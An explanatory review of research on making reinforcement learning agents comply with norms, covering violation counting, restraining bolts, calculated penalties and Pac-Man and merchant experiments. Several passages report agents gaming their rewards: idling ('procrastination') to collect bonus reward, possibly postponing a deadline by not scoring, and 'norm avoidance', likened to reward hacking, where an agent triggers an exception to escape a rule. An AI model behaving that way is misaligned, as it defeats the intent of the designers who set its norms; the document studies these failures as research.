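Neufeld calls this look-up table a "normative filter". It can supply the answers for an action filter, the yes-or-no penalty or the violation count. Unlike the action filter in the earlier Pac-Man tests, it does not remove any actions itself. Neufeld took the idea of computing in advance from shields, but the table requires no model of how the environment responds to the agent.

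The merchant's norms use only two labels, "in_danger" and "attacked", so there are four combinations to check for each action. Building the table took 484 milliseconds. The paper compares training times with the prover and with the table.

| Training games | With the prover (ms) | With the table (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 732.62 | 3.34 |
| 1,000 | 1,508.54 | 6.87 |
| 2,000 | 3,028.99 | 14.14 |
| 3,000 | 4,541.65 | 20.85 |

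The table cuts training time by about 99.5%. The absolute times are puzzling, because 500 games in 733 milliseconds is about 1.5 milliseconds per game. That is barely more than a single query took in the Pac-Man tests, and a game has many steps. Neufeld also describes the 484 milliseconds as very minor, although they would use up two thirds of the time saved over 500 games. Both oddities would disappear if the training times were really in seconds, and the percentage would stay the same.

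Each label that the norms mention doubles the size of the table, so twenty labels give more than a million combinations for each action. Many of these combinations may never occur in the environment, and Neufeld suggests leaving out those the designer can identify.

The table also removes a weakness of the original method. In the thesis, the agent records counts as it trains, so any state-action combination it hasn't tried keeps its initial count of 0 and looks harmless. A table computed in advance has the right count for every combination. But the violation values still come from experience, and they take priority, so an agent in an unfamiliar state can choose badly.

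Counting makes the agent somewhat easier to check. Whenever the agent takes an action with a count above 0, a reporting module can run the prover for that state and save the norms in force, the available actions and the number of violations for each action. The prover stays off the rest of the time.

The designer also has to retrain the agent if the norms change. Neufeld found no clear way to combine the method with estimated Q-values, which large environments require. The method relies on the same lexicographic choice that left Pac-Man standing still in the full-size maze. *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, 2024) still describes integrating deontic logic effectively into reinforcement learning as an open challenge.

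### Splitting a norm in two

A plain count of violations depends on how the designer divides the rules. If the designer splits one norm into two that are always broken together, the same action counts as two violations instead of one.

Listing a norm twice has no effect, because the algorithm counts obligatory statements rather than rules. A second rule that also yields O(negotiate) doesn't change the count. This improves on the older fallback for deadlocks, where listing a norm twice doubled its influence. But two rules that yield differently worded obligations still count separately.

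Suppose, in a case not in Neufeld's paper, that the goods belong to a customer and a further norm forbids the merchant from unloading them. Fighting and unloading both end the attack, so their violation values tie and the agent chooses between them by the count.

| How the designer writes the norms | Violations if it fights | Violations if it unloads | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 2 | 2 | Fights, for the task reward |
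| The duty to negotiate becomes "make an offer" and "make peace" | 3 | 2 | Unloads |
| The ban on unloading becomes "do not unload" and "keep the goods" | 2 | 3 | Fights, whatever the task reward |

In the middle row, unloading counts as both making an offer and making peace. In the last row, every action except unloading counts as keeping the goods. The merchant's behaviour depends on which of the three versions the designer writes, even though a lawyer might regard them all as the same code.

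The same flaw appears without any splitting when norms differ greatly in importance. The paper illustrates contrary-to-duty obligations with a well-known example from deontic logic, in which one must not kill, but anyone who does must kill gently. Killing gently counts as one violation, while jaywalking and littering at the same time counts as two. An agent that breaks ties by counting violations therefore chooses to kill gently rather than jaywalk and litter, if each option involves a single non-compliant step.

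Neufeld's order of priorities limits the damage from splitting a norm. The yes-or-no penalty is the same however many norms an action breaks, so splitting a norm cannot send the merchant down a route with more non-compliant steps. It can only change the choice between actions whose violation values tie. However, the penalty does depend on whether a lasting violation counts once or at every step. Rule r1 forbids being in danger, so the merchant receives a penalty for every step it spends there. A norm against entering a dangerous area would penalize it once for each area, however long it stayed.

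The 2024 paper does not discuss the objection. Neufeld mentions weighted violations only as a possible extension, for cases where an agent cannot satisfy both of two norms and one should take priority, although the norms do not contradict each other.

Weights would let a designer correct for splitting a norm. A norm with weight 1 could become two norms with weight ½ each, and breaking both would count as much as breaking the original. Weights would also deal with the gentle killer, since killing could have a far higher weight than littering. But the logic doesn't show when two norms are halves of one, so someone has to notice this and decide how much each half matters. A plain count was supposed to make that kind of judgement unnecessary. If the weights applied only when violation values tie, they would at least leave the number of non-compliant steps unchanged.

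Later work adds weights but does not settle the matter. In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) give each norm its own penalty and use a computer search to find suitable penalties. To compare policies, they score each norm as (maximum violations − actual violations) / maximum violations. An agent that breaks a norm once scores 0.5 on it if a game allows at most two violations, and 0.99 if it allows 100. This keeps a norm from dominating the comparison merely because an agent can break it at every step.

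It does not correct for splitting, because each half of a divided norm receives its own full score. Neufeld and colleagues do not discuss this problem. They multiply each score by a number b raised to a power that depends on the norm's priority, and in their main search b is 10. At that setting, eleven fragments of one norm together outweigh an undivided norm one priority level higher.

They also searched for penalties in the merchant game. The search found different penalties from those an earlier method had calculated, but the merchant learned the same policy. Its behaviour in this game is therefore consistent with more than one view of how heavily to penalize each violation.

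## Ranked norms with calculated penalties: normative restraining bolts

Violation counting treats all norms as equally important, so a designer cannot rank one of the merchant's norms above another. Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and Radu Florin Tulcan next gave each norm its own penalty, then found a way to calculate the penalties from a ranking. They started from the restraining bolt, a method for adding rules to a learning agent. The name comes from a device in the Star Wars films that keeps droids obedient.

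### Extra reward for meeting a specification

De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018), in *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, consider an authority that wants to restrict someone else's agent. The two may describe the world in different terms. In one example, a robot at a party knows where the drinks, snacks and guests are. The authority wants it to bring every guest exactly one drink and one snack, and to serve no alcohol to minors. Checking this requires knowing each guest's identity, age and previous orders, none of which the robot perceives.

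The restraining bolt is a separate program with its own sensors and a list of pairs (φᵢ, rᵢ), each a formula and a reward. The formulas are written in a version of linear temporal logic for finite runs. The bolt keeps an automaton for each formula. At every step, it adds rᵢ to the agent's reward if the run so far satisfies φᵢ, and it passes the state of each automaton to the agent. The robot still has no information about anyone's age, but it can use its progress on each formula to choose its actions.

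De Giacomo and colleagues prove that an agent can learn an optimal policy using only its own observations and the automaton states. They assume that the bolt's other observations would not help the agent predict what happens next. This assumption fails if the guests change from one party to the next, because the right thing to do with a glass of wine then depends on a guest's age, which the automaton states do not indicate.

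In the tests, one agent played Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, and the bolt added reward for clearing the columns from left to right. Another agent moved a small robot around a 5-by-7 grid and had to visit cells of each colour in a fixed order. Both agents learned their tasks. De Giacomo and colleagues chose training time limits that always let the agent find a policy that met the specification, so the results show that the method can work but not how reliably. They also leave open how large the extra rewards should be.

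### Why the agent gains by idling

All these specifications describe a task that the agent can finish, and each test run ended as soon as the agent finished. Most norms have no such end point. One example, from Ciabattoni and Neufeld's summary for AIhub, is "if pedestrians are present at a crossing, stop". In logic, "if p, then q" is true whenever p is false, so a car on an empty street satisfies this norm at every step, and a restraining bolt would reward it each time.

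Suppose the bolt adds 1 point per step, the discount factor is 0.99, and delivering a parcel earns 50 points and ends the run. A car that parks on an empty street forever collects 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100 points. A car that delivers the parcel collects only 51 points in total, even if the customer is one step away, so the car learns to stay parked.

A smaller reward might get the car moving but fail to stop it from breaking the norm. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts* (2024) that sometimes no reward can do both. In their example, a merchant earns 50 points for extracting a resource and 100 for each one it brings to market. A norm forbids it to take wood, and the bolt adds r points for every step at which the merchant has not just broken the norm. They compare three policies from the moment bandits attack, using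 a discount factor of 0.9.

- The merchant fights its way out, takes only ore and sells it.
- It fights its way out and takes wood as well. This forfeits r once but earns another 50 points at the tree and 100 at the market. Obeying the norm is better only if r > 50 + 100 · 0.9⁶ = 103.14.
- It stays where it is and keeps trying to flee, which never works, until its injuries end the run and cost it 50 points. This takes five steps longer than going to market, and each step earns r. Going to market is better only if r < 59.99.

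No r meets both conditions. With a discount factor of 0.8, the same formulas would give a range for r of about 76 to 123. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned the discount factor for the agent's main task. In their experiments, merchants did get stuck in cycles to collect more reward, which the researchers later called "procrastination".

The original restraining bolt partly solves this problem. A formula can include a special statement, "Done", so that the bolt gives its reward only at the end of a run. The merchant then gains nothing extra by idling. However, once the merchant breaks the norm, it has lost the reward and has no reason to avoid breaking the norm again.

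### Obligation as liability to a sanction

Neufeld and colleagues instead penalise violations. They took the idea from the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who proposed in the 1950s that statements about obligation could be translated into statements about necessity and a sanction. As Smiley, in *Relative necessity*, summarises the proposal, an action is forbidden if doing it entails the sanction, and obligatory if omitting it does. In symbols, with S for the sanction and □ for "necessarily":

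O(A) = □(not A → S)

*Andersonian Deontic Logic, Propositional Quantification, and Mally* (Lokhorst, 2006) gives a positive form, in which A is obligatory if "the good thing" implies A. If "the good thing" means that there is no sanction, the two forms are equivalent in classical logic, where "no sanction implies A" means the same as "not A implies a sanction".

An obvious objection is that many offenders escape punishment. Lobovikov, in *A New (Non-andersonian) Attitude to Reducing the Deontic Modalities*, concludes that violations do not necessarily lead to sanctions, and that Anderson's system describes a desirable state of affairs rather than the actual one. The objection is weaker for a learning agent, because the program that detects a violation can also subtract the penalty every time. But it applies again if the program misclassifies the situation. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues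 warned that faulty object recognition in images would lead to undeserved penalties and missed ones.

A normative restraining bolt is a list of pairs (φᵢ, −rᵢ), where each rᵢ is positive and each φᵢ is a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent breaks a norm. For the crossing, the formula is "eventually, pedestrians are present and the car is not stopping". The bolt gives no reward or penalty on an empty street, so the car gains nothing by waiting there.

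### Deadlines, exceptions and duties after a breach

Most of the norms in the tests follow one of three patterns. In these patterns, b is the condition that triggers the norm, a is what the agent must do or keep true, and d is a deadline.

| Norm | Violation specification |
|---|---|
| Whenever b holds, a must hold too | Eventually b holds and a does not |
| Once b holds, a must stay true until d | Eventually b holds, and a then fails before d |
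| Once b holds, a must become true before d | Eventually b holds, and d then arrives before a has been true |

A permission requires a second formula, whose reward cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant loses 100 points for extracting wood, but it may extract wood when it is carrying none. In that case, the bolt adds 100 points whenever the merchant extracts wood. The two amounts must match exactly, since a larger reward would give the merchant a net gain for extracting wood and a smaller one would leave part of the penalty in place.

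Contrary-to-duty obligations need their own penalty. Suppose a designer combined the merchant's two duties in one formula, "always stay out of danger, and always unload if bandits attack you there". Entering a dangerous area would make the whole formula false, whether the merchant then unloaded or fought. With two separate formulas, the merchant gets one penalty for entering the area and another for fighting.

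The bolt also has to register repeated violations. Once "eventually the merchant is in danger" becomes true, it stays true for the rest of the run, so the automaton could never register another violation. Neufeld and colleagues therefore reset the automaton after each violation. They return it to its previous state for a duty to keep something true until a deadline, so that the duty continues, and to its initial state for the other two patterns. Without the reset, the merchant entered a second dangerous area that it could have avoided, because it would be punished either way.

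The bolt takes much less computation than the theorem prover, since the agent only looks up each automaton's next state in a table. But it cannot draw inferences from constitutive norms. In the earlier merchant game, the prover used a definition to infer that unloading counts as negotiating. With the bolt, the designer has to write "unload" into the formula.

### Penalties by trial and error

In the 2024 tests, Neufeld and colleagues chose the penalties by hand: 5 for being in danger, 120 for failing to unload during an attack and 50 for missing a sunset deadline. After 5,000 training games, each merchant behaved as intended. The one with the deadline, for example, took a shorter and less profitable route to reach the market in time.

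A penalty has to outweigh what the agent would gain by breaking the norm. That gain depends on the prices, the distances, the discount factor and everything the agent might do afterwards, and an agent that learns without a model has none of this information in advance. The designer therefore has to guess a penalty, train the agent, see what it does and try again. If two norms conflict, their penalties also need to be in the right proportion.

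The size of a penalty is a poor measure of how much the norm matters. The penalty for failing to unload is 24 times as large as the penalty for being in danger, probably because a merchant that unloads gives up all its goods and so needs a strong incentive to do it.

### A ranking instead of penalties

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan have the designer rank the norms and an algorithm calculate the penalties. MORL stands for multi-objective reinforcement learning.

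The agent keeps one table of Q-values for its task, Q, and one for each norm i, Qᵢ. Each violation of norm i adds −1 to that norm's objective, so a policy's value for that norm, Vᵢ, is minus the expected discounted number of violations. The agent takes the action with the highest Q + r₁ · Q₁ + r₂ · Q₂ + …, where the penalties r₁, r₂, … are the weights. This is scalarisation, and the total reward is the same as with an ordinary normative restraining bolt.

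Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if no other policy has a higher Vᵢ for any norm in any state. This requirement is stronger than the one in the earlier papers, where all violations shared one penalty. Neufeld and colleagues prove four theorems.

1. A maximally compliant policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of every norm. This follows directly from the definition of Vᵢ.
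2. A maximally compliant policy exists if every state has at least one action that is best for each of the norms taken by itself. This condition fails if, for example, one norm requires the merchant to go through a dangerous area and another forbids it.
3. A prioritised compliance policy, which is the result of lexicographic choice among policies with the norms in order of rank, always exists, even if norms conflict.
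4. With the penalties that the algorithm calculates, every policy that maximises the weighted sum is a prioritised compliance policy.

An ordered normative restraining bolt consists of the violation specifications, the labels they refer to and a strict ranking of the norms. The third theorem has no condition about norm conflicts because each lower-ranked norm only narrows the set of policies that remain after the higher-ranked norms are applied. The fourth theorem covers only exactly optimal policies, so an agent that has trained too little may still break a high-ranked norm unnecessarily.

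### Calculating the penalties

The algorithm builds on work by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, who proved that a large enough weight exists, as mentioned in the discussion of the penalised Pac-Man. It runs once, before training.

1. Combine the environment's states with the states of all the automata.
2. Find every policy that would be best for some choice of positive penalties, with the weight of the task fixed at 1. The method is convex hull value iteration, which works like ordinary value iteration but keeps a set of value vectors for each state instead of a single number.
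3. Compare these policies norm by norm in order of rank to find the prioritised compliance policy.
4. Use linear programming, a standard method for optimising under constraints, to find the penalties with the smallest sum that give this policy a higher score than every other policy by at least a small margin.

An invented example with two norms illustrates the last two steps. The merchant must reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. It can follow one of three policies, and the example omits discounting for simplicity. The penalty is r₁ for missing the deadline and r₂ for entering a dangerous area.

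| Policy | Deadlines missed | Dangerous areas entered | Task value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay near home | 1 | 0 | 0 | −r₁ |
| Go through one area | 0 | 1 | 40 | 40 − r₂ |
| Go through two areas | 0 | 2 | 90 | 90 − 2r₂ |

The ranking selects the policy that goes through one dangerous area, because it meets the deadline with the fewest such areas. r₂ must be at least 51 for this policy to outscore the two-area policy by a margin of 1, and r₁ must then be at least 12 for it to outscore staying near home by the same margin. The algorithm returns these two values.

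The higher-ranked norm gets the smaller penalty because going to market is already worth 40 points to the merchant, and the penalty for missing the deadline only has to make up the rest. If the merchant's goods became worthless, it would score −12 for staying near home and −51 for going through one area under the same penalties, so it would stay near home and miss its most important deadline. The penalties enforce the ranking only for the task reward that the algorithm used to calculate them.

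The algorithm also needs a model of the environment, because value iteration uses the probability of every outcome. The agent can then learn without the model. But the algorithm has in effect found the prioritised compliance policy before the agent starts training, so a designer with a model could compute that policy directly.

Calculating the penalties can also take a lot of computing time. The number of policies to compare can grow as fast as the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so ten states and four actions could give about a million policies. Each automaton multiplies the number of states. In the worst case, an automaton's size is doubly exponential in the length of its formula, though Neufeld and colleagues find that the automata for most norms stay small. *Preemptive Restraining Bolts* (2023) instead uses a logic about the past, whose formulas a program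 can evaluate from the present step and a few facts recorded at the previous one.

### The merchant with a deadline

Neufeld and colleagues tested the method on three versions of the merchant game. In the first, the merchant must reach the market before sunset and, with lower priority, stay out of dangerous areas. Every route to the market passes through one dangerous area. A second lies on a more profitable route, but the merchant can avoid it.

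With only the danger norm, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out. With both norms, it went through the first area, took the safe route round the second and reached the market before sunset, although the dangerous route would have earned more. The calculated penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for being in danger. The deadline norm has the higher rank but the smaller penalty, as in the invented example and probably for the same reason.

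Calculating these two numbers took about two and a half hours on one processor core, with up to 256 GB of memory allocated. The other two tests were much easier and resemble tests from 2024 for which the researchers had set the penalties by hand.

| Violation | Penalty set by hand, 2024 | Calculated penalty, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Being in danger | 5 | 2.9 |
| Failing to unload when bandits attack | 120 | 67.7 |
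| Extracting wood | 100 | 88.1 |

The merchant behaved as intended with either set of penalties. The calculated penalties are smaller because the algorithm searches for the lowest ones that work. A designer who guesses will tend to set penalties too high, which often does no harm when norms do not conflict. In the test with the deadline, however, too large a penalty for danger would have kept the merchant at home.

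### Switching norms off and on

Each norm has its own table of Q-values, so the agent can suspend a norm without retraining. It multiplies that norm's term in the weighted sum by 0 while the norm is suspended and by 1 while it is in force. The designer may have to recalculate the penalties of the remaining norms, but this only requires rerunning the linear programming.

The third merchant test used this switch. The merchant was forbidden to extract wood, but after 15 steps a new permission allowed it to do so if it was carrying none. The merchant left the first tree alone, took wood from the second once the permission applied, and took no more after that.

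None of the four theorems covers a change of norms. The Q-values describe what the agent can expect if it keeps following its learned policy, which took the old norms into account. Suppose a merchant has trained under a complete ban on wood. The task value of walking towards a distant forest then includes no income from wood, so if the designer lifts the ban, the merchant may still not go there. It would take wood from a tree it happened to pass, which is close to what the test checked.

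### Searching for penalties in Pac-Man

Tables of Q-values and convex hull value iteration are infeasible for Pac-Man. In 2026, Neufeld, Thorsten Engesser and Martin Tappler adapted normative restraining bolts to deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. They used two standard methods. A deep Q-network estimates the Q-value of each action. Proximal policy optimisation adjusts the probability of each action directly and limits how far the policy can change in one update. In both methods, the network receives 83 features of the game and the current state of every automaton.

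Neufeld and colleagues also gave up the strict ranking. Under a strict ranking that puts avoiding collisions first, a self-driving car would never leave the garage, because any journey risks a collision.

A search replaced the calculation. A program tries penalties between 50 and 5,000, trains five agents with each combination, runs each agent for 1,000 games and scores the results. The score is the sum of norm scores and powers of b introduced in the previous section, plus the average task reward as a fraction of its maximum. The program uses the scores to choose which penalties to try next, and stops after 100 combinations. For a ban on eating ghosts, the search found a penalty of 1,637, about eight times the 200 points a ghost is worth.

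Most of the guarantees from 2025 no longer hold. The fourth theorem does not apply because no algorithm derives the penalties from a ranking. The agent learns from a single combined reward, so it lacks the separate values for each norm that would let a designer switch one off. For any given penalties, changing an exactly optimal policy to reduce violations of one norm still increases violations of another or lowers the task reward, but a neural network may never reach such a policy.

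### Results with neural networks

The maze is 5 by 18 cells and contains 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts. The maximum score is 1,795. The "vegan" norm forbids eating ghosts, and the "vegetarian" norm permits eating the blue one. A new norm, "hungry", requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before his score reaches 100, so it conflicts with the vegan norm, over which it has priority. Each row of the table averages 20 separately trained agents, which played 10,000 games each. DQN stands for deep Q-network and PPO for proximal policy optimisation.

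| Norms | Method | Games in which Pac-Man missed the deadline | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Games won | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 64.7% | – | 84.2% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 72.7% | – | 85.2% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | – | 0.009 | 93.1% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | – | 0.005 | 89.2% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | – | 0.053 | 89.9% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | – | 0.024 | 87.7% | 963 |
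| Hungry | DQN | 12.1% | – | 82.4% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO | 5.6% | – | 83.2% | 1,441 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 40.6% | 0.093 | 18.1% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 3.6% | 1.032 | 81.7% | 909 |

Without norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game. The vegan norm cut this to fewer than one per hundred games, and the agents won more often. When the hungry norm required one ghost and the vegan norm forbade the rest, the PPO agents ate almost exactly one per game, and more than one in only 5.6% of games.

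The DQN agents failed at this combination. They missed the deadline in 40.6% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9.3%, so in at least half of their games they did neither. Their score must never have reached 100 in those games, because the formula counts a violation only when the deadline arrives. Unlike the merchant, who cannot delay sunset, Pac-Man can put off his deadline by not scoring. The figures do not show whether the agents learned to do this or simply played badly. If they learned it, this is norm avoidance, and penalising violations has not entirely removed the incentive to idle.

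In a further test, a contrary-to-duty obligation required Pac-Man to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost. The agents almost always obeyed it. With this obligation, the DQN agents also missed the deadline far less often, in only 11.9% of games, and they won 77.4% of games. They ate more ghosts as a result, 0.86 per game. Neufeld and colleagues do not explain why an additional norm should help.

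The search does not always find the best penalties. When the hungry and vegetarian norms applied together, the penalties it selected led DQN agents to miss the deadline in 17.3% of games and eat 0.206 forbidden ghosts per game. Another set lowered these figures to 7.8% and 0.052, with about the same number of wins. For the same two norms, increasing b, which brings the scoring closer to a strict ranking, slightly improved compliance with the hungry norm but made the agents break the vegetarian norm much more often.

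The agents with restraining bolts were compared with two other methods, which use logic to plan around violations and need an abstract model of the game. With the vegan norm, agents trained by the better of these methods, OFTEN-DEEPRL, ate 0.06 ghosts per game, compared with 0.009 and 0.005 for the agents with restraining bolts. With the vegetarian norm, the DQN agents with restraining bolts scored higher than OFTEN-DEEPRL's but broke the norm more often, 0.053 times per game against 0.03. The comparison is uneven because the agents with restraining bolts trained on more games.

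Finally, Neufeld and colleagues trained DQN agents on images of the game instead of the 83 features. With the vegan norm, the agents ate only 0.0009 ghosts per game. With the vegetarian norm, they ate 0.10 forbidden ghosts, since the blue and orange ghosts both turn very pale when scared. Training failed whenever the hungry and vegan norms conflicted. The penalty for eating a ghost is immediate, but the penalty for not eating one comes only when the score reaches 100, and the agents could not learn what had caused this later penalty.

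## How each system settles a conflict between norms

Suppose an agent must break either a major norm, A, once or a minor norm, B, three times, with one breach per step. Both courses bring the same task reward. The systems described so far differ in which course the agent should choose.

### One breach of A or three of B

In this table, A has the weight of the cleaning robot's self-protection norm, 200, and B has the weight of its courtesy norm, 5. The figures are undiscounted.

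| Rule of choice | Breaking A once | Breaking B three times | The agent breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 1 | 3 | A |
| Weights of 200 and 5 | 200 | 15 | B |
| A ranked above B | 1 breach of A | No breach of A | B |

One breach of A carries a penalty of 200 and each breach of B a penalty of 5, so the agent will break A if that avoids more than 40 breaches of B. Discounting raises this threshold. With γ = 0.99 and one breach of B per step, it takes 51 breaches of B to outweigh an immediate breach of A. If the norms were ranked instead of weighted, the agent would accept any number of breaches of B to avoid one of A.

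The Pac-Man filter evaluates only the present step, not the whole choice. At that step, breaking A and committing the first breach of B each defeat one rule. If the two actions are otherwise equal, they tie, and the agent chooses by Q-value, ignoring the two further breaches of B. The penalised Pac-Man agent compares a penalty of −1 with three penalties of −1, so it breaks A, as does the merchant that counts violations.

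With ordered restraining bolts, the designer ranks A above B and the algorithm makes the penalty for A more than three times the penalty for B. If the agent could avoid 100 breaches of B by committing one breach of A, the algorithm would raise the ratio above 100. The agent still adds up penalties, but breaches of B never outweigh a breach of A in the environment for which the algorithm calculated the penalties, though they might in a larger one.

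### Overridden norms that cost nothing

In defeasible deontic logic, the superiority relation can settle the case of the driver with the dying child:

```
r1:             ⇒  O(not speed)
r2:  emergency  ⇒  O(speed)
r2 > r1
```

Neufeld specifies that only the stronger of two conflicting rules applies, so speeding in an emergency carries no penalty.

Weights lead to the same choice, but the agent is still penalized for the norm it breaks. If the speed limit has a weight of 5 and the penalty for failing the child is 200, ten steps of speeding add up to a penalty of 50, so the agent speeds. The penalty also gives it a reason to speed for no longer than necessary, which seems right, and a reason to avoid emergencies. The second incentive does no harm here, because a parent cannot plan a child's illness. But a hospital car that may decline calls would learn to decline the urgent ones, unless another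 norm obliged it to accept them. When the emergency comes from outside and the agent ought to respond, it is better to have no penalty for breaking the overridden norm.

The opposite holds when the agent causes the emergency, like the courier who double-books deliveries. A delivery car that is allowed to speed when its medicine is about to spoil could even cause the emergency on purpose by making a profitable detour first. If speeding still counted as a violation and the car put compliance first, it would skip the detour.

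Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this kind of behaviour norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits a flaw in its reward. The thesis presents π-NoCCHIO, a system for reinforcement learners in which advisers representing several stakeholders exchange arguments about whether a norm applies. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can reinstate the norm by defeating the first argument. One of the thesis's examples is a ban on speeding, which "there is an emergency" might defeat and "the patient is already in an ambulance" might reinstate. A defeated norm does not bind the agent, so π-NoCCHIO is open to the same abuse as the superiority relation.

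Alcaraz studies norm avoidance in settings that differ in three respects:

- whether the agent itself or an outside source defeats the norm;
- whether the agent could have reached its goal in full compliance;
- whether the agent has a second goal that it can reach only by way of a state that defeats the norm.

The second goal matters because it gives the agent a reason to enter such a state other than avoiding a norm. For example, a car that detours to deliver a second urgent parcel is not necessarily doing so to escape the speed limit.

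A designer can sometimes avoid a conflict between norms by writing them differently. *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints* (Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter, 2023) discusses a well-known example about a holiday cottage. There must be no fence, but if there is one, it must be white. If the cottage is by the sea, a fence is allowed and breaks no rule. A white fence inland still breaks the first rule, and painting it white only avoids a second violation. If a programmer treated the duty to paint the fence as an exception to the ban, the ban would no longer cover white fences inland.

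The designer of a restraining bolt faces the same choice. They can write a permission to speed in emergencies, whose reward cancels the penalty, or rank the duty to hurry above the speed limit, in which case speeding remains a violation at the speed limit's lower rank. An automaton can record whether the car made a detour, so a more precise permission could exclude emergencies that followed one, but the designer would have to foresee each way the car could exploit the permission.

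### Contradictory rules and unlucky circumstances

Kasenberg and Scheutz start from the philosopher Lou Goble's definition, under which two duties conflict if both apply and it is impossible to fulfil both. This covers two situations that need different treatment. The rules about speeding contradict each other as written. The merchant's duties to reach the market before sunset and to stay out of dangerous areas are logically compatible, and they conflict only because every road to the market on that map runs through a dangerous area.

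The superiority relation can only settle conflicts between rules whose conclusions contradict each other. A designer could specify that the deadline beats the danger norm, but this would have no effect, because neither rule concludes the opposite of the other. The Pac-Man filter partly avoids this problem by translating norms into bans on particular moves at the current position. If one norm then requires a move north and another forbids it, their conclusions contradict each other, and the relation can decide between them. But a conflict several steps ahead produces no contradiction until the agent reaches it.

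The agents that learn from a yes-or-no penalty can avoid such a conflict in advance, but they cannot prefer a course of action that leads to a minor violation over one that leads to a major violation. The planner and the ordered restraining bolts can, because they compare whole courses of action and treat each norm separately.

These two systems can also handle contradictory norms, though somewhat clumsily. If the planner has the norm "always p" with a weight of 200 and "always not p" with a weight of 5, it suspends the lower-weight norm at every step. Every policy incurs a penalty of at least 5 per step, so that penalty doesn't affect the agent's other choices. If the norms conflict only in emergencies, the agent incurs the penalty only then, which gives it a reason to avoid emergencies.

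The next table compares the five systems from the earlier sections with π-NoCCHIO. All the guarantees discount later violations, except the filter's, which concerns one step at a time.

| System | Source of the signal | Priority between norms | Overridden norm | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner for the cleaning robot | Automata for temporal formulas | Weights | Costs its weight at each suspended step | Lowest expected violation cost, given a complete model |
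| Pac-Man filter | Theorem prover | Superiority relation, then rules applied minus rules defeated | No violation | No forbidden action while a permitted one is available |
| Penalised Pac-Man agent | Theorem prover | Superiority relation | No penalty | Fewest expected forbidden actions, if the learned values are exact |
| Merchant that counts violations | Theorem prover or look-up table | Superiority relation, then a count to break ties | No violation | Fewest expected non-compliant steps, if the learned values are exact |
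| Ordered restraining bolts | Automata for violation formulas | Strict ranking, converted into penalties | Violation at its own rank, unless a permission cancels it | Fewest expected violations in order of rank, if the policy is optimal |
| π-NoCCHIO | Stakeholders' arguments | Arguments that defeat or reinstate norms | Does not apply | None so far; Alcaraz leaves formal guarantees to future work |

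### Ranks between classes and weights within them

A designer may want to allow trade-offs between some norms but not others. Before describing their planner, Kasenberg and Scheutz sketch a scheme for this that sorts norms into strictly ordered classes. If two norms from different classes conflict, the agent may ignore the one from the lower class. Within a class, each norm has a weight, and the agent obeys the set of compatible norms with the greatest total weight.

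Suppose A is in the upper class, B stays in the lower class with its weight of 5, and a new norm C joins B with a weight of 12. The agent must choose between breaking A once, B three times or C once. It rejects breaking A, whatever the other figures are. It then compares 15 for B with 12 for C and breaks C. If two breaches of B were enough, their total would be 10 and the agent would break B instead.

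The planner uses only weights. Giving human safety a weight of 40,000 has much the same effect as putting it in a higher class, because one injury counts as much as 200 steps of damage to the robot. Kasenberg and Scheutz leave lexicographic ordering to future work. Other researchers had already combined ranks and weights in the planner for the car that overtook obstacles. The Tufts group's 2020 planner uses a preference ordering, according to Neufeld and colleagues. Neither of these two planners accounts for chance.

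Answer set programming has this mixed scheme built in. The programmer writes rules, and a solver searches for sets of statements, called answer sets, that satisfy all of them. The programmer can also add weak constraints, which an answer set may violate for a penalty. Each weak constraint has a weight w and a level l, written [w:l]. The solver first minimises the total weight of the violated constraints at the highest level, then does the same at each lower level in turn.

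Hatschka and colleagues use weak constraints to encode norms. In one of their examples, which goes back to Plato, someone has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but their child needs to go to the hospital. The duty to help the child has level 3 and the promise has level 2, so the only answer set contains the duty to help. The violated constraint for dinner still adds 1 to the total at level 2, but the solver uses this total only to compare answer sets, not to train an agent.

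The recommended approach is to put obligations on different levels when one always matters more than another, and on a shared level with suitable weights when several lesser obligations together can match a greater one. If three obligations on the same level have a weight of 1 each and a fourth has a weight of 3, violating all three is as bad as violating the fourth, while violating only two is better. In [weight:level] notation, giving A [1:3] and B [1:2] ranks them strictly, while giving A [200:2] and B [5:2] makes 40 violations of B as bad as one violation of A.

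A designer who doesn't want to assign levels by hand can state which obligations outrank which others. An algorithm then gives the lowest level to every obligation that outranks no other, removes those obligations, and repeats the process with the next level up until none remain. This can rank obligations that the designer never compared. For example, if there are three obligations, X, Y and Z, and the designer states only that X outranks Y, then Y and Z share the lowest level and X gets a higher one, so X also outranks Z. Hatschka and colleagues don't mention this side effect, but they do acknowledge that their encoding makes all obligations comparable and that some normative systems may contain obligations that are not.

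The designer has to list which actions exclude each other, because the solver does not detect conflicts that arise from circumstances. The list can depend on the situation. In the paper's example, someone can normally watch a film while browsing the internet, but perhaps not on an old smartphone.

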